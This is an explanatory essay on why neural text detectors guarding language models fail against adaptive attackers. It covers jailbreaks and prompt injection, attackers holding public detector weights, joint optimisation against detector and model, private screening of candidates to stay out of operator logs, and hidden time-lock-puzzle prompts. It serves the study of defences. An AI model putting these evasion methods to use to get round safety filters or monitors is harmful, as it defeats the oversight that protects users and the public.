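# Why text classifiers are weak defences against optimised adversarial inputs when the attacker can see or copy them

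## Text detectors, their attackers and what an attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. Companies that build products on large language models (such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to text) often use a classifier to score the model's inputs or outputs, and the application blocks any that score too high. A classifier used this way is a *detector*, and the language model it protects is the *protected model*. A detector is easy to add because it doesn't require retraining the protected model.

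Detectors are usually neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade how to construct inputs that make neural networks err. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search on their own computer, unobserved and for as long as they like, for an input that gets past the detector and still works on the model it protects. Whether the search succeeds depends a good deal on what the attacker can see.

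Detectors of this kind face two sorts of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user's input gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them when it reads the material for a user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the victims differ too. Jailbreaks mostly yield material that could harm the public, while injections harm a particular user, whose assistant might leak private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails.

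### From text to a score

A detector first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has fixed. The result is a raw score, or *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who studied detectors for images, write the raw score of an input x as D(x) and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function:

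p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D(x)))

A raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 4 becomes about 0.98, and a score of −4 becomes about 0.02. The application blocks the text if the probability is above a threshold.

Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* is a small detector that anyone can download after accepting a licence. It gives each text a probability for each of three categories: benign, injection and jailbreak. For text that a user types, Meta suggests using only the jailbreak probability. For search results and tool outputs, it suggests adding the injection probability, because such material should not contain commands to a model. In Meta's worked examples, a request for a poem gets a jailbreak score of 0.00001, and a command to ignore previous instructions gets 0.99994. With the two probabilities added, a service's report that the user has logged in scores 0.02, while a report that instead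 contains a command to send the user to an outside address to reset their password scores 0.97.

Whoever runs the application sets the threshold, and that choice matters more than summary figures suggest. In the model card for the detector's successor, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the old and new versions score almost the same on a measure that covers all possible thresholds (0.987 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, the old version catches 21.2% of the jailbreaks in Meta's private benchmark and the new one catches 97.5%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also set the threshold according to the share of ordinary conversations they are willing to refuse, which is 0.1% in their main comparison.

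OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional detector collect thousands of texts that people have marked safe or unsafe, then train the detector's weights on regularities that separate the two groups. Training doesn't use the written policy behind the labels, so the detector can only approximate that policy from the examples.

Some newer detectors are themselves language models. Meta's Llama-Guard-4-12B, with 12 billion parameters against Prompt Guard's 86 million (not counting the part that stores the vocabulary), generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and then lists which of fourteen hazard categories the text falls under. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text and reasons before giving a verdict, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. These verdicts still depend on numerical scores, because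 a language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with Llama Guard's weights can therefore see how probable "unsafe" was, even when the output is "safe".

### Before the model, after it, or across the exchange

An *input detector* scores the prompt before the protected model answers, and an *output detector* scores the answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard 4 can serve as either. According to Meta, filtering inputs catches harmful content early, while filtering outputs gives the protected model a chance to answer a harmful prompt safely, so that nothing needs to be blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

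The attacker's task depends on whether the detector checks the protected model's input or its output. The attacker writes every character that an input detector scores, at least in their own part of the prompt. They can influence what an output detector scores only through the model, which they have to steer into producing text that passes.

Checking the prompt with one detector and the reply with another still leaves a gap, because neither detector checks the two together. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's earlier pair of detectors, attackers got through by scattering a forbidden request across a long, otherwise harmless prompt, so that no part looked suspicious, and by having the model answer in coded language that meant little without the question. The remedy was an *exchange detector*, which scores the prompt and then, as the model generates its reply, repeatedly scores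 the reply together with the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two arrangements by having people try to break them. Testers looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange detector, which is slightly under half the rate. The comparison is based on few vulnerabilities, and the systems guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The exchange detector cost about 50% more to run.

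### Adversarial examples and gradients

Given a natural image x that the classifier labels l, Carlini and Wagner call an image x′ an *adversarial example* if it is close to x but gets a label other than l. It is *targeted* if the attacker chose the new label in advance. Closeness matters for images because the attacker usually wants people not to notice the change.

That condition mostly does not apply to text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, observe that people do not check what goes into a language model, so an attacker gains little by making the change invisible. The attacker is limited by the length of text the model accepts, which is generous. An adversarial example against a text detector is therefore any text constructed to make the detector give the wrong verdict.

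The standard tool for finding one is the *gradient*. Treat the detector's score as a function of all the numbers that represent the input. The gradient lists, for each of those numbers, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Someone who has it need not guess which changes help. They shift every number a little in the direction that lowers the score, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Each round takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, which is cheap, but the backward pass requires the weights. (Text resists this more than images do, since nobody can change a word by one per cent.)

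### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. A *zero-knowledge* adversary attacks the underlying model without knowing that there is a detector. A *limited-knowledge* adversary knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. A *perfect-knowledge* adversary has the detector's parameters and can use them to fool both the detector and the model at once.

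Ranking attackers by what they know reduces the testing needed. If an attack designed with access to the detector's weights fails, the same attack without that access will fail too. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector succeeds, better-informed attackers need not be tested. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the limited-knowledge case worth testing only when an attacker unaware of the detector fails and one with full knowledge succeeds. The test then measures how much the defence depends on secrecy.

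Nasr and colleagues classify attackers on language models by their access to the system. An attacker with *white-box* access has the weights and can compute any score or gradient. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs, and is much better off if the system returns a score for each one rather than just a final result. The attacker can use scores to see which phrasing came closer to succeeding and improve it in small steps. If the system returns only final results, the attacker can't measure progress until the result changes. Users of a hosted chat service are generally in this last position, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from a detector or from the protected model.

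These two schemes measure different things, so an attacker can rank low on one and high on the other. For example, an attacker may know which detector an application uses and how its makers trained it, but see only refusals. In both schemes, "white-box" and "perfect knowledge" include the detector's parameters. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence is an *adaptive attack*, whether or not it uses gradients.

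Researchers disagree about which attacker to plan for. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security custom of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness an aspirational goal and prefer to study the grey-box case, in which the weights of the detector and of the protected model stay secret. They also limit the attacker's computation, to 513,000 model evaluations in their experiments, because a defence that makes attacks take much more computation is useful even if a patient attacker could eventually beat it. Their approach is reasonable for a detector whose weights are secret, but many detectors' weights are not secret.

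### Who has the weights

Jain and colleagues have another reason for setting the white-box case aside. Someone who holds an open model's weights can fine-tune it (continue its training on a few examples of their own) until it stops refusing, and then has no need for adversarial inputs. OpenAI acknowledges this in the model card for its open gpt-oss models, and adds that after release it cannot add more safeguards or revoke access. Detectors are even easier to remove, because anyone running an open model on their own machine can delete the line of code that calls the detector.

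The argument holds when the attacker controls the whole system. It doesn't cover a company that runs an application on its own servers and guards it with a detector that anyone can download. The attacker cannot inspect or change the detector in use, but can study an identical copy. This is the clearest case of real white-box access, and what it requires is publicly available. Groq, for instance, offers developers Meta's detector as a hosted service on its *Prompt Guard 2 86M* page. Hugging Face, the site from which most people fetch open models, showed 897,744 downloads of the first Prompt Guard in a single month in mid-2026, even though Meta advises developers in its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation to move to the newer version. Downloads don't measure how many applications rely on the detector, but they make a small number unlikely.

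In prompt injection, the attacker can be someone other than the user. If someone runs an open model at home as an assistant that reads their email, for example, the attacker is the person who wrote the email. The attacker cannot remove the detector, and the user doesn't want to. But if the detector is public, the attacker has white-box access to it even though the whole system runs on the user's machine.

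The attacker's knowledge is still incomplete. They have to find out or guess which detector the application uses. The application sets the threshold, so it does not come with the weights, but an attacker can aim for a score well below any plausible value. Many operators will also have followed Meta's advice to fine-tune Prompt Guard on their own data, so the public version is only a *surrogate*, a model similar to the one in use. The attacker may also lack the weights of the protected model, if its developer keeps them private. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests used the reverse set-up, in which the attacker had the model but not the detector.

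Anthropic's exchange detector is at the other end of the scale. The company fine-tuned it from its own Claude Haiku and has not published the weights, so an attacker would need an insider or stolen weights to get white-box access.

### What the publishers say

Publishers of open detectors acknowledge the problem with varying candour. Meta wrote in the first Prompt Guard card that the model "is not immune to adaptive attacks" because it is openly released, which lets attackers use known recipes to construct inputs that mislead it. In the card for version 2, under the heading "Vulnerability to Adaptive Attacks", Meta warns that "adversaries may develop sophisticated attacks specifically to bypass detection" but no longer mentions the public weights. Meta also says Llama Guard 4 "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks".

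OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard names two limitations: a dedicated classifier with enough labelled data can be more accurate, and the model is slow and costly to run. It states that robustness to jailbreaks is "less important" here than in models built for end users, because the recommended uses are internal. But a detector used internally still has to judge text that outsiders wrote. OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure whether known jailbreaks draw harmful answers out of gpt-oss-safeguard when someone uses it as a chatbot. They do not measure whether a hostile text can obtain a false verdict of "safe".

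The nearest thing to evidence on that point is a test in which a user tries to make the model say a phrase that its standing instructions forbid. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.512 out of 1, against 0.639 for the ordinary model OpenAI built it from, and the larger one also did worse than its parent (0.728 against 0.780). OpenAI writes that it does not yet know why the safeguard models tend to lag on tests of this type. This test also measured chat use, so the figures are only suggestive, but there is some reason to worry that a detector that takes its policy as an instruction could be misled by instructions in the text it checks. Fortune (2025), reporting on the release, said that open safety classifiers help researchers improve safeguards but also make it easier for attackers to study and bypass them.

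Meta gives two reasons for using Prompt Guard anyway. The first, which few people would dispute, is that less motivated attackers fall back on stock phrases that are easy to catch. The second is that a detector narrows the space of successful attacks, because an input has to get past both the detector and the protected model, and the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier for the detector to spot. Meta does not report in the card how much the space shrinks when an attacker optimises against both at once.

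## Why a detector that is accurate on tests can still be evaded

Meta is probably right that a detector narrows the space of successful attacks. The detector can still fail against someone who searches the space that remains. The argument that it will fail has four premises:

1. Some inputs both pass the detector and work on the protected model.
2. An attacker can combine these two aims into one search, by optimising a single quantity that rewards both (a *joint objective*).
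3. On text, this search succeeds at a cost the attacker can bear.
4. The attacker has the detector, or a good enough substitute.

If all four premises hold, the attacker ends up with an input that beats the system, however well the detector did on its tests. The attack is impossible if no such inputs exist, and impractical if finding one takes a century of computing. Having a copy of the detector matters less, because an attacker without one can still search by querying the live system.

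Carlini and Wagner came close to demonstrating the whole argument for images in 2017, when they bypassed ten detection methods and found that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. The argument is less settled for text. Nasr and colleagues beat several text detectors without using gradient-based attacks, which they still consider unreliable on language models. How much computation the search takes is therefore open to dispute, though it is easier to answer whether suitable inputs exist at all.

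### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers usually test a detector on a fixed collection of attacks and report the share it catches. For example, ARBITER, the detector introduced in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), caught 96.15% of the jailbreaks in a public collection not used in its training. Its developers describe this as robust.

Using D(x) for the detector's score and t for the threshold, the test estimates an average:

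miss rate = the probability that D(x) < t, for an attack x drawn at random from the collection

The attacker searches for the input with the lowest detector score among all those that work on the protected model, rather than drawing inputs at random, and succeeds if that score is below the detection threshold t. A detector's average accuracy on test inputs puts no limit on how low this minimum can be. A detector that misses only one attack in a million could still give a low score to an input that works.

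Any miss rate above zero shows that some inputs can get past the detector and still work on the protected model, provided that at least one of the missed attacks does. Some won't, because a collection of old jailbreaks contains many that don't work on newer models. A perfect score doesn't show that no such inputs exist. If a detector catches 1,000 attacks out of 1,000, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and that estimate covers only attacks like those in the collection. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably be different, because attackers can always invent new ones.

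The simplest way to evade an accurate classifier is the *test set attack*, described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) calculates that if the classifier errs on a share r of inputs, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find an error, and can then submit that input indefinitely. Against an image classifier with a 2% error rate, this takes about 50 tries, and over 10,000 submissions the classifier is wrong about 99.5% of the time. Goodfellow applies the same reasoning to detectors of faked images. Even if a detector is 99% accurate, a propagandist needs only one fake that passes, and passing makes that fake more credible.

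Published robustness figures are often averages over starting inputs. Researchers typically pick images at random, look for the most damaging small change to each, and report how often the classifier is still correct. As Goodfellow points out, this tests the worst case for the change but only the average case for the starting image. A real attacker may also be able to choose that image, and an attacker writing text can usually choose the whole input.

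Making a classifier's errors rarer slows down an attacker who guesses, but it may not stop one who has the weights, because gradients can lead them to errors that random sampling would almost never hit. One well-known gradient attack finds an error in most undefended models almost every time, although the inputs it can produce make up a tiny fraction of all inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* mostly takes the view that a classifier should be easier to attack if it is wrong about more of the possible inputs. Goodfellow, one of its authors, disagrees in the paper. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and his view fits better when the attacker has the weights.

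There is also a geometric argument that even rare errors tend to be close to most other inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that on a sphere with very many dimensions, any classifier that gets a small constant fraction of points wrong has an error close to most of the others, however the errors are arranged. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that for linear classifiers of small photographs, if 1% of random disturbances of size 5.54 cause an error, then some disturbance of size 0.23 causes one too. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, an adversary could reliably find errors on the sphere data in networks that were wrong less than once in a hundred million times.

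But the sphere data is synthetic, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The theorem is also about how near the errors are, which matters little to an attacker who can write any text. For text detectors, it is more relevant that a persistent search still found errors when the error rate was tiny.

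### Three thousand blind tries

Suppose an attacker generates candidate attacks by some method, that 1% of them pass the detector, and that a tenth of those that pass also work on the protected model. Each candidate then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of success. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This reaches 50% after 693 tries and 95% after about 3,000. A detector that stops 99% of attacks therefore holds out for a few thousand attempts by someone who learns nothing from failure. (A formula of the same form appears in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), where it gives the chance that the riskiest of n future queries exceeds a chosen level.)

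Without a copy of the detector, the attacker has to send all 3,000 candidates to the live system. The detector blocks about 2,970 of them, and an operator who keeps logs could notice so many blocked requests. With a private copy, the attacker can test the candidates against the detector without the operator seeing, then send only the 30 or so that pass. If each of those has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The operator sees about 30 requests, none of which the detector flagged. If the attacker also has the protected model's weights, they can test those 30 privately too, and the operator sees only the attack that worked.

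Goodfellow draws the same contrast with face recognition. Someone who tests patterned glasses at a guarded door risks arrest every time, but someone who can buy the same recognition system can test the glasses at home. Defenders can sometimes detect attackers who are still searching for an input that works. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes how designers of digital watermarks detect attackers by their unusual number of queries close to the detector's decision boundary, and applies the idea to machine learning. This only works if the defender can monitor the queries, so it doesn't help against an attacker who has a private copy.

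Treating the candidates as independent is a simplification. Those built on the same idea tend to fail together, so 3,000 variations on a bad idea may amount to only a handful of independent tries. Assuming that a tenth of the passing candidates work could also be too generous, since the changes that get a text past the detector may stop it working as an attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured part of this loss of performance. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. The researchers are not much reassured by this, because the wide variation suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce performance less.

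However, few serious attackers guess blindly. A search guided by scores or gradients may take far fewer than 3,000 tries, or may succeed where blind guessing never would. The 3,000 figure is best read as a rough measure of how little protection a 99% block rate gives by itself.

Some real detectors do much better than the one in the example. In tests of Anthropic's latest system, people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, an attacker would need nearly 600,000 of them for a 95% chance of success. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one success, and it depends on who is trying. Against an earlier version, participants in the company's bounty programme found no single jailbreak that made the model answer all the target questions in nearly as much detail as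 an unprotected model. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a lower threshold costs

A defender could lower the threshold so that fewer attacks pass, but some harmless texts also score high, and harmless texts usually far outnumber attacks. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% blocks 500 of every million harmless requests, and one with a rate of 10% blocks 100,000.

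Both rates are close to measured ones. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's latest system flagged 0.05% of all queries, and some of those flagged may have been real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues write that a refusal rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, had limited the practical use of an earlier system. By contrast, a filter tested by Jain and colleagues flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate they call untenable. The filter blocks text with high *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

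This trade gets worse as attacks become rarer. If 100 in a million requests are attacks, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every attack it could stop.

Lowering a detector's threshold burdens the operator much more than an attacker who has a copy of the detector. Suppose the lower threshold cuts the share of candidate attacks that pass from 1% to 0.1%, and a tenth of those that pass still work. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker now needs about 30,000 blind tries instead of 3,000, but can screen them on their own machine. The operator turns away legitimate users every day. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user's instructions, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

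Defenders can partly avoid this constraint by doing something milder than refusing. The first stage of Anthropic's system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second detector that uses more compute. That would be too much traffic to refuse. The second detector still has to decide what to block, though, so the same constraint applies to its threshold.

### Detection and robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting tampered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly despite the tampering, when the changes are limited in size.

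Suppose an attacker can move an ordinary input x, whose correct label is y, by a distance of at most ε. A plain classifier is *robust* at x if it gives the label y to every input within distance ε of x. A classifier with a detector can also reject inputs, so it is robust at x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within that distance. The *robust risk* is the share of ordinary inputs at which the classifier is not robust.

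Tramèr proved that any system combining a classifier and a detector, with robust risk β at distance ε, can be turned into a plain classifier with robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier runs the original system on the altered input and copies its label unless the detector rejects the input. If it does, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts and copies that input's label.

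To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The original x is then within the area searched, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted input. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input and therefore at most ε from x. A detector robust at ε accepts no wrongly labelled input within that distance, so the label is correct. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Being able to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of change a system can withstand.

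The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so the theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists. For the same reason, Tramèr notes, proofs that robust classification is computationally hard do not carry over to detection. He thinks the result still matters because the known obstacles to robust classification seem to come more from a shortage of data than of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data.

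Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was claimed to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Tramèr thinks the main reason for such claims is that most of the developers tested their detectors against fixed attacks and then concluded that they would resist all attacks.

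Jain and colleagues cite the theorem as implying that a strong detector should be as hard to find as a robust model. For text, this needs another qualification besides the one about computing time, because the theorem assumes that the attacker makes a change of limited size. That size is measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going via B), such as the number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. A detector that is robust to ten such edits may still fail against a completely new text.

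The theorem gives a reason to doubt that adding a detector avoids the problem of robustness, which researchers have struggled with for years. It doesn't prove that text detectors must fail or show how often they do.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, drop the limit on the size of the change. They prove that for some language models no fast input detector can work, if a cryptographic tool called a *time-lock puzzle* exists. This is a puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The standard example is to compute

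r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square a number t times in sequence, and that extra computers don't help. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut and get the answer almost at once.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and gives it this string instead. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The protected model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A detector without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

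The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the detector runs much faster than the protected model. The last assumption is realistic, since a detector is normally much smaller than the model it guards. The theorem also assumes that the protected model is built to look for hidden puzzles, which is unrealistic because there is no reason to think that ordinary chat models do this.

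Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but reply that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a fair warning, but not evidence about any detector in use. They also conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, which goes further than their theorem. They prove that no fast input filter works for every possible model, but a company only needs a filter that works for its own model.

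Two further theorems cover slower detectors, including ones more powerful than the protected model, as long as the detectors can't break standard encryption. Both theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker can use to encrypt requests. A sabotaged model might do this, but most jailbreaks and prompt injections don't involve such cooperation.

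A separate theorem covers output detectors, and it holds even if the detector has more computing time than the model. In the theorem, the harm in an answer depends on a hidden message that neither the detector nor the model can check for. Ball and colleagues accept that output detectors are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that case than to the theorem's.

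None of these results depends on the attacker seeing the detector. The hidden prompts would pass a secret detector as easily as a published one, so the theorems cannot show how much publishing a detector's weights helps an attacker.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can keep its error rate low on arbitrary inputs, even when the attacker has white-box access and unlimited computing power. The learner must be free to abstain, and it must see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it classifies any of them. It abstains on few ordinary inputs. The proof covers sets of classification rules of limited complexity. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), both abstaining and seeing the batch in advance are necessary, and without the batch the task is impossible even for rules as simple as intervals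 on a line. A detector that judges each request as it arrives does not have this batch. A team can review a day's traffic as a batch, but only after the protected model has already answered.

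## How one input is optimised against the detector and the model together

The second premise is that an attacker can optimise one text against both the detector and the protected model in a single search. Separate searches aren't enough, because a text optimised against only one of them may be blocked by the detector or have no effect on the model.

### The joint objective

A *loss* is a number that gets smaller as an input gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker starts with two of them. L_model(x) is small when the protected model responds to the input x as the attacker wishes, and L_detector(x) is small when the detector scores x as harmless. The usual joint objective is a weighted sum:

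L(x) = L_model(x) + λ · L_detector(x)

The attacker chooses a positive weight λ, which sets how much success against the model they will trade for a lower detector score. If λ is close to zero, the detector score has little effect on the search, which finds inputs that would work on the model but that the detector blocks. A very large λ leads the search to harmless inputs, such as a request for a poem, which pass the detector but don't make the model do what the attacker wants.

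The gradient of the sum is the model's gradient plus λ times the detector's. An attacker with both sets of weights can therefore search in the same way as against a single network, but must run both networks at each step.

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) searched for malicious PDF files that a detector would pass, adding to the detector's score a weighted term that rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tested their own image detector with attacks that used a weighted sum of a classifier's loss and the detector's loss. With 30% or 40% of the weight on the detector's loss, the detector did little better than chance and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the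 images correctly.

### A search with two numbers

Suppose an input is two numbers, (a, b), and the attacker starts at (0, 0). The protected model complies when 2a + b is at least 4. The detector flags the input when 2a − b exceeds 1.

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector takes the shortest route to an input that works on the model, which ends at (1.6, 0.8), a distance of 1.79 from the start. The detector flags this input because 2a − b is 2.4 there. An attacker who knows both rules looks for the nearest point that satisfies both, which is where the lines 2a + b = 4 and 2a − b = 1 cross. That point is (1.25, 1.5), at a distance of 1.95, only about 9% farther than the input that was flagged.

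Minimising the joint objective leads to this point if the weight λ is right. The model's loss is −(2a + b) and the detector's is 2a − b, so the direction of steepest descent is (2 − 2λ, 1 + λ). The table shows the result of following that direction until the model complies.

| λ | Direction | Where the model first complies | 2a − b there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | The detector flags it |
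| 7/17 (about 0.41) | (1.18, 1.41) | (1.25, 1.5) | 1 | It passes, at distance 1.95 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | −4 | It passes, at distance 4 |
| 2 | (−2, 3) | Nowhere | – | The model never complies |

Any weight from 7/17 up to, but not including, 5/3 leads to an input that beats both.

Now replace the detector with one that flags whenever 2a + b exceeds 3. Every input that works on the model has a sum of at least 4, so the detector flags all of them. No evading input exists, and no choice of λ or amount of computing will produce one. (The detector also blocks inputs with sums between 3 and 4, which would have done no harm. That is its false-positive cost.)

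The first detector measures something only loosely related to what makes the model comply, so it misses some of the inputs that work. The second measures the same thing the model responds to, and its threshold is strict enough to also flag inputs that fall short of making the model comply.

Most detectors presumably fall in between. Suppose the detector flags whenever 2a + 0.9b exceeds 3, which is nearly the perfect rule. The nearest evading input is then (−3, 10), at a distance of 10.4, almost six times the distance needed without the detector. This detector would be excellent for images but much less reassuring for text, where the attacker needn't stay close to any original. A small set of inputs that both fool the model and evade the detector may be enough for the attacker, even if it lies far from ordinary inputs.

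Metzen and colleagues expect only a small subset of the inputs that fool a neural network classifier to also fool a fixed detector, but they found some by attacking both together.

### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to bypass ten detection methods in 2017. The methods came from seven recent papers, and they tested each one at the three levels of knowledge described earlier. Most of the tests used two standard collections, MNIST (70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They measured how much an attack changed an image by its *distortion*, the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one when each pixel value is treated as a coordinate.

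One of the ten methods closely resembles the detectors that companies put in front of language models. It is a separate neural network, trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it was 98% accurate at detecting adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it.

To attack it with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function. The classifier gives each of N labels a raw score and picks the highest. The combined function keeps those N scores and adds one more, for an extra label that means "adversarial":

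extra score = (detector's raw score + 1) × (highest of the N scores)

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If the detector's raw score is 0.5, the extra score is 12, which is higher than 8, so the combined function returns "adversarial". If the detector's raw score is −0.5, the extra score is only 4, so the combined function returns the classifier's label. An attacker who gives their chosen label the highest of the N + 1 scores has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Carlini and Wagner could then run their existing attack on the combined function as though it were a single network.

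The attack succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. The paper reports this increase as about 10%, though the two figures differ by nearly 13%. In another of the ten methods, the classifier itself learns an extra "adversarial" category. The attack also succeeded every time against this method, at a distortion of 2.26. On CIFAR-10, both methods increased distortion by less than 5%.

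The limited-knowledge attacker had half of the training data, and the defender trained on the other half. Against the classifier with the extra category, this attacker succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against a classifier with no defence. The distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence. So having the exact weights allowed a much smaller change to these images, but the attacker could succeed without them.

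Carlini and Wagner also attacked the kind of detector that Metzen and colleagues had built, which takes its input from the classifier's internal layers rather than from the image. The attack needed 34% more distortion, up from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

Some of the detectors had learned side effects of particular attacks. One told natural MNIST digits from adversarial ones by a statistical difference that came from the border pixels. These are almost always exactly zero in the original images, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave them unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame.

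The least effective approaches used another neural network, or extra layers, as the detector. Carlini and Wagner don't find this surprising, since a search that can fool one network can plausibly fool two. The result is relevant outside image research mainly because most text detectors are neural networks too.

### The detectors that raised the cost

Two of the ten methods made the attack noticeably harder. One, *kernel density estimation*, compares the network's internal representation of an image with its representations of training images that have the same label, and rejects the image if they differ too much. On MNIST this raised the average distortion needed from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it didn't work, because the detector scored 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

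The other method uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs the classifier about 30 times with different parts off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but the distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it became about five times larger, though still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner call this the only method of the ten they had not completely broken.

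Dropout helped because the attacker couldn't know which parts of the network would be off. They had to find an image that worked across many random versions of the network, which is about as hard as attacking a network whose weights they don't have. Randomness therefore removed part of the advantage of white-box access. The gain, however, was that the attacker had to distort the image more. An attacker who writes text would instead have to search for longer.

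### How a poor search makes a weak detector look strong

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with a combined function like the one above, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. If they had stopped there, it would have looked fairly robust against an attacker with full knowledge.

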